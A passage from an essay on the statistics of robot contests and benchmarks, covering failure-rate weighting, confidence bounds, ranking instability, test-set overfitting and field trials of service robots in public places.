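Here *f_k* is the failure rate in scenes of kind *k*, and *w_k* is the share of such scenes in the home. Suppose a robot fails to recognise 60% of overturned chairs and 5% of upright ones. If half the chairs in a contest are overturned, it fails on 32.5% of them. In a home where one chair in a hundred is overturned, it fails on about 5.6%. Organisers can measure the two failure rates in a contest, but someone has to observe homes to find the weights. If the organisers publish only the overall figure, a buyer who knows the weights still cannot calculate the failure rate in a home.

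The mix of scenes can even reverse a ranking. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares a new model with π0.5 on LIBERO-Pro, which makes four kinds of change to the simulated LIBERO tasks. Both models had been trained on LIBERO. These are their success rates, with the changes grouped by how well π0.5 coped:

| Model | Two changes that π0.5 handles well | Two changes that π0.5 handles badly | Average of all four |
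|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.8% and 96.0% | 0.75% and 20.8% | 53.3% |
| New model | 73.3% and 60.2% | 57.4% and 57.5% | 62.1% |

π0.5 leads by about 29 percentage points on the first pair of changes and trails by about 47 on the second. The π0.5 figures come from an earlier study, so the two sets of runs may differ in other ways, but differences in procedure would have to be very large to explain both gaps. A buyer would need to know which changes are common in the intended home.

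A contest can also make failures look too rare, as the hand-picked objects of 2011 and Amazon's choice of product versions probably did.

### From clean runs to safety

A robot that completes 30 runs without a failure may still fail quite often. If its failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, it has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* runs without failing. The highest failure rate that is compatible with *n* clean runs at 95% confidence is therefore

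$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a failure rate of 9.5%, a robot that does 20 jobs a day would fail about twice a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 30 runs are too few to establish that.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that bounds of this kind do not hold under distribution shift. Thirty runs without a failure in one flat give no bound for the flat next door. The survey also notes that runs may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot works continuously.

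That last problem is central to *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks in which nobody tidies up between jobs. A part that the robot drops during the first job may block the third. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore treats a whole run as the statistical unit unless the analysis accounts for the dependence between jobs in another way. Suppose a robot completes all 30 jobs in three runs of ten. In the extreme case, where all jobs in a run succeed or fail together, the 30 successes are only as informative as three independent successes, and the failure rate could be as high as 63%.

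A robot can also complete a task unsafely without losing points, since contests such as BEHAVIOR deduct nothing for damage. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) distinguishes a benchmark, a standardised test for comparing systems, from certification, in which an independent body confirms in writing that a product meets specific requirements.

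Safety standards often specify difficult targets for a sensor. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes test pieces for sensors that detect people. These are cylinders or cones the size of a body or limb, and one of the required coverings is a black material that reflects only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers. A household contest might never include a person in such trousers, so a robot could win it with a sensor that can't detect people wearing them.

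Even these tests have gaps. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards assume healthy adults who have been told about the risks of their workplace, whereas a public park also has children. They add that a litter robot could pick up someone's medical supplies or push over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers. Picking up the medical supplies would be a recognition error, which a contest would probably record as one false positive.

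### From a rank to a better robot

If one robot succeeds in three runs out of ten and another in five, the second ranks higher. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a success rate, shows how little this says about which robot is better:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 11% to 60% for the first robot and from 24% to 76% for the second.

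One robot may be better than another even when their intervals overlap. As Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) explain in *AnyRank*, a direct test of the difference can detect gaps that comparing intervals would miss. Here, though, a direct test doesn't help, because if the robots were equally good and eight of the 20 runs succeeded, chance would produce a gap of two or more successes about 65% of the time. Even if the true success rates were 30% and 50%, the worse robot would match or beat the better one in about a quarter of such contests.

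A tester would need about 93 runs per robot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. For robots that succeed 60% and 70% of the time, *Physical AI* gives the number as 356. Badithela and colleagues report that researchers usually judge a robot policy on 20 to 30 physical runs, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 60 for studies of robots that handle objects.

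Ranking many entries is harder still, because ten entries form 45 pairs. The usual correction divides the accepted 5% risk of error among all the pairs, which leaves about 0.1% for each and greatly increases the number of runs needed. Badithela and colleagues' method, AnyRank, also begins by giving each pair a share of the risk. But once there is enough evidence to decide a pair, its share passes to the undecided pairs, which then need less evidence. AnyRank also uses the results so far to choose which robot to run next. The tester can stop at any time and publish a partial ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. In their experiments, AnyRank took up to 50% fewer physical runs than other methods with comparable guarantees.

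Graded scores can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which 18 runs with a graded score established a gap that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail runs. However, the result then measures average progress rather than completed tasks.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge shows how more runs help to distinguish between entries. In 2025, the winners completed 62 of 500 hidden runs and the runners-up 57. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +5, so the complete success rates do not show which system was better. In 2026, the organisers ran each of the leading entries 2,000 times. The winner's lead of 7 points has an interval from about 4 to 10, but the gap of 1.6 points between second and third place could be due to chance. These calculations treat the runs as independent, although runs of the same chore may be correlated.

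Contests in medical imaging offer the most detailed evidence about unstable rankings. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, examined 150 contests held up to the end of 2016. They then took all the 2015 contests in which programs outlined structures such as organs or tumours, and recalculated the rankings on new sets of test cases drawn at random from the original ones. The winner stayed first in only 21% of the tasks when they scored entries by overlap with the correct outline, and in 9% to 11% when they used two versions of a distance between outlines.

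Small changes in scoring could be just as disruptive. The two distance measures differ only in whether the largest errors count in full, yet in one task the entry ranked last of ten under one measure came first under the other. Rankings also depended on which expert had drawn the correct outlines. The preprint of the study, *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), reports a task in which two thirds of the losing teams could have come first, depending on which single test case was left out.

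Half of the medical tasks had 20 test cases or fewer, which probably explains much of this instability. Many robot contests have similarly few runs, though their simulated versions at least avoid disagreement between experts, because the simulator supplies the correct answer. Only 6% of the medical tasks reported a statistical test, but the organisers of any contest can resample the runs and publish how often the winner stays first, which requires only a little computing time.

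### From a score to an ability

Entrants optimise for what is scored. In 2019, for example, the leading teams claimed complete certainty about labels because doing so raised their scores. A high score is good evidence of an ability only if entrants cannot get it more easily without that ability.

A team can easily tune its entry to the test itself. *The Ladder* (2015) explains how this can happen even when the correct answers are secret. Each time a team submits an entry and sees its score, it learns a little about the answers. After hundreds of submissions, it may have selected a version that happens to suit these test cases. Kaggle therefore limits how often teams can submit and splits the test in two. Teams see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking.

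A physics contest on Kaggle with nearly 2,000 participants illustrates the danger. The leader on the public part had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished eighth on the private part, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). Later resampling showed that first place was secure, but second and third could have swapped.

But such cases seem to be rare. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little sign that teams had tuned their entries to the public part of the test data. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that the two scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

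ImageNet gives the same reassurance over a longer period. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process by which the original organisers had gathered their photographs. They searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period, had paid workers check the labels, and assembled 10,000 new test images. Every model did worse on these, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. Recht and colleagues divide the rise in error into three parts:

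$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{tuning to the old test}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{harder pictures}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

*L_S* and *L_S′* are a model's error rates on the old and new test images. *L_D* and *L_D′* are the rates it would have on unlimited images from the same two sources. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about 1 point either way. If tuning had caused the fall, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because researchers had had more years to adapt them to the old test. Instead, the accuracies followed a line:

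$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The better model loses less, and the models' ranking stays almost the same. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the pictures they had collected, the models regained nearly all of their original accuracy.

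This supports using contests to choose between image classifiers, but robot contests often lack the conditions that made the results stable. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of the exceptions they found to tiny test sets or to splits that were not random. In one of these contests, which used brain recordings, the organisers had divided the test data by person. Robot contests often have both features. For example, all the test images in the 2019 challenge came from three homes, so a team that did well might have been lucky with one of them.

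Direct evidence from robotics is also less comforting. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes fitting a model to the particular test cases from fitting it to the narrow range of conditions they come from. In CALVIN, a simulated test in which an arm carries out chains of five instructions, models are trained on three table scenes and tested on a fourth. When the researchers changed the conditions, later models lost more performance than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues looked for this pattern in ImageNet and did not find it.

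A block-stacking test in the same study shows how this can affect vision. The better models coped when the researchers reversed the instruction, but their scores dropped sharply when a block rested on a stack. The test's single fixed camera makes it hard to judge a block's height. The researchers suggest the models may have learned to assume that every block sits on the table. That assumption always worked in the original test, so the score could not reveal it.

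Scores on LIBERO raise a similar doubt. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and, without further training, in 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scoring more than 90% on the standard test could fall to 0.0% when the tasks were altered, and concludes that these models repeat memorised movements without really perceiving the scene. But 0.0% is a worst case, and a model that keeps 96% under two kinds of change must be doing more than replaying one movement, although it may rely on memory for an object's position. *Physical AI* also cites an audit that found many published improvements on LIBERO were not statistically significant.

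### Scoring single functions as well as whole tasks

Several European contests score a robot's subsystems separately from the whole robot. Winfield and Studley trace this practice through RoCKIn, an EU contest, and euRathlon, a search-and-rescue robot contest, to the European Robotics League. Task benchmarks measure how well the complete robot does a job, while functionality benchmarks test one subsystem, such as object recognition, in a precisely defined setup.

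The two scores together help to locate failures. Suppose a robot recognises 90% of objects in the functionality test, reaches its destination 95% of the time and grasps 80% of the objects it is given. If these steps were independent and equally reliable during a task, it would complete

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \approx 0.68$$

or 68% of its tasks. If it completes only 40%, better recognition in the functionality test would not be the obvious remedy. The loss probably occurs where the parts meet, or the task is harder than the separate tests. The robot may stop where a chair hides the object, for instance, while the recognition test always showed the object from the front. A recognition score of 50% would instead make vision the first suspect.

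The HomeRobot organisers supplied the robot with correct object outlines. This gives more direct evidence than a functionality benchmark because the test takes place during the task itself, but it requires a simulator or a room full of measuring equipment, while a functionality benchmark needs only a table and some objects. The software-only league of 2009 served a similar purpose.

Organisers can also build a test of one function into a task. *Preserving HRI Capabilities* (Suriani and Nardi, 2023) describes a coffee-shop contest held in Bologna in 2021 as part of the European Robotics League's SciRoc project. A robot had to report the state of six tables, take a customer's spoken order, and bring the items from the counter. In every run, the staff left out an item or supplied a wrong one, and the robot had to notice and correct the mistake. Customers took the items from a tray, so a weak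 gripper could not cause a failure.

This makes a missed mistake easier to interpret than a missing product in Amazon's contest. Still, the robot may have failed to recognise the item, or it may have misheard the order and then correctly recognised the wrong item. Suriani and Nardi report that speech was the hardest function for the six teams. The robot's performance class depended on how many achievements it collected. A separate record of orders heard and items recognised would have distinguished the two causes, but Suriani and Nardi do not publish one.

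### Contests and trials in public places

In *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, an account of a contest for remote-controlled robots, Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024) argue that contests correct for the overly favourable conditions in which researchers often test robots in their own laboratories. Memmesheimer and colleagues think contests are still too orderly to show how a robot will work in daily use. Between 2023 and 2025, they evaluated three robots first in controlled settings and then in a park, a library and a pedestrian underpass.

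The park robot, which looks for cigarette butts and bottle caps and sucks them up, provides the best comparison. The evaluators scattered a known number of items so that they could count what it missed:

| Place | Items missed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial lawn, two runs | 7 in each run | Unfamiliar litter, such as rubber bands and cable ties |
| Park lawn in Munich | 7 of 23 | The robot steered around people and skipped the ground near them, and some caps were stuck in the grass |
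| Gravel in the same park | 0 of 15 | |

The robot missed seven items on each kind of lawn, but for different reasons. On the artificial lawn, most misses involved objects outside its training data, as in open-set conditions. In the park, most misses occurred because the litter never came into the recognition software's view or because the robot could not pick it up. A contest on the artificial lawn would have identified a weakness in the robot's vision but would not have predicted its main problem in the park.

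The trial in the park also shows why contests need ground truth. For the 41-minute run on the lawn, the robot's log lists 219 collected items, including 206 cigarette butts. Most of them had already been lying in the park, but the software also counted rotten leaves as butts. Nobody knew how much litter was there before the run, so the log cannot show what share the robot found. Scattering known items makes it possible to count how many of them the robot misses. To count false positives, someone would have to empty the robot's bin and sort the contents.

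Field trials also tend to have few runs. Memmesheimer and colleagues ran each cleaning robot only once or twice per setting. The library robot's success rates of 35.7% and 43.18% come from one scored conversation each, so the increase is not evidence that the robot got better. The underpass robot removed all ten coffee spills in the controlled test but spread the coffee around in the later one, with a single run in each. A contest with a hundred runs in the same rooms would be more useful for comparing two robots.

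A trial in real homes could measure how often a chair lies on its back, a person blocks the view or an object is of an unknown kind, which a contest cannot do. It would need many homes, since a hundred runs in one kitchen provide little evidence about other kitchens. The researchers could place known objects in each home and count how many the robot misses. They could also record ordinary scenes to estimate how much weight to give each of a contest's failure rates.

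Accident reports would be another source, but Winfield and Studley point out that no agency is responsible for investigating accidents with robots at home. If a home robot mistakes a laptop for a plate and ruins it, the owner may complain to the manufacturer, but researchers will probably never hear of it. Winfield and Studley also write that personal care robots in private homes are not subject to any regulatory oversight, which seems too broad for the EU, where Memmesheimer and colleagues list the Machinery Regulation among the laws relevant to service robots.
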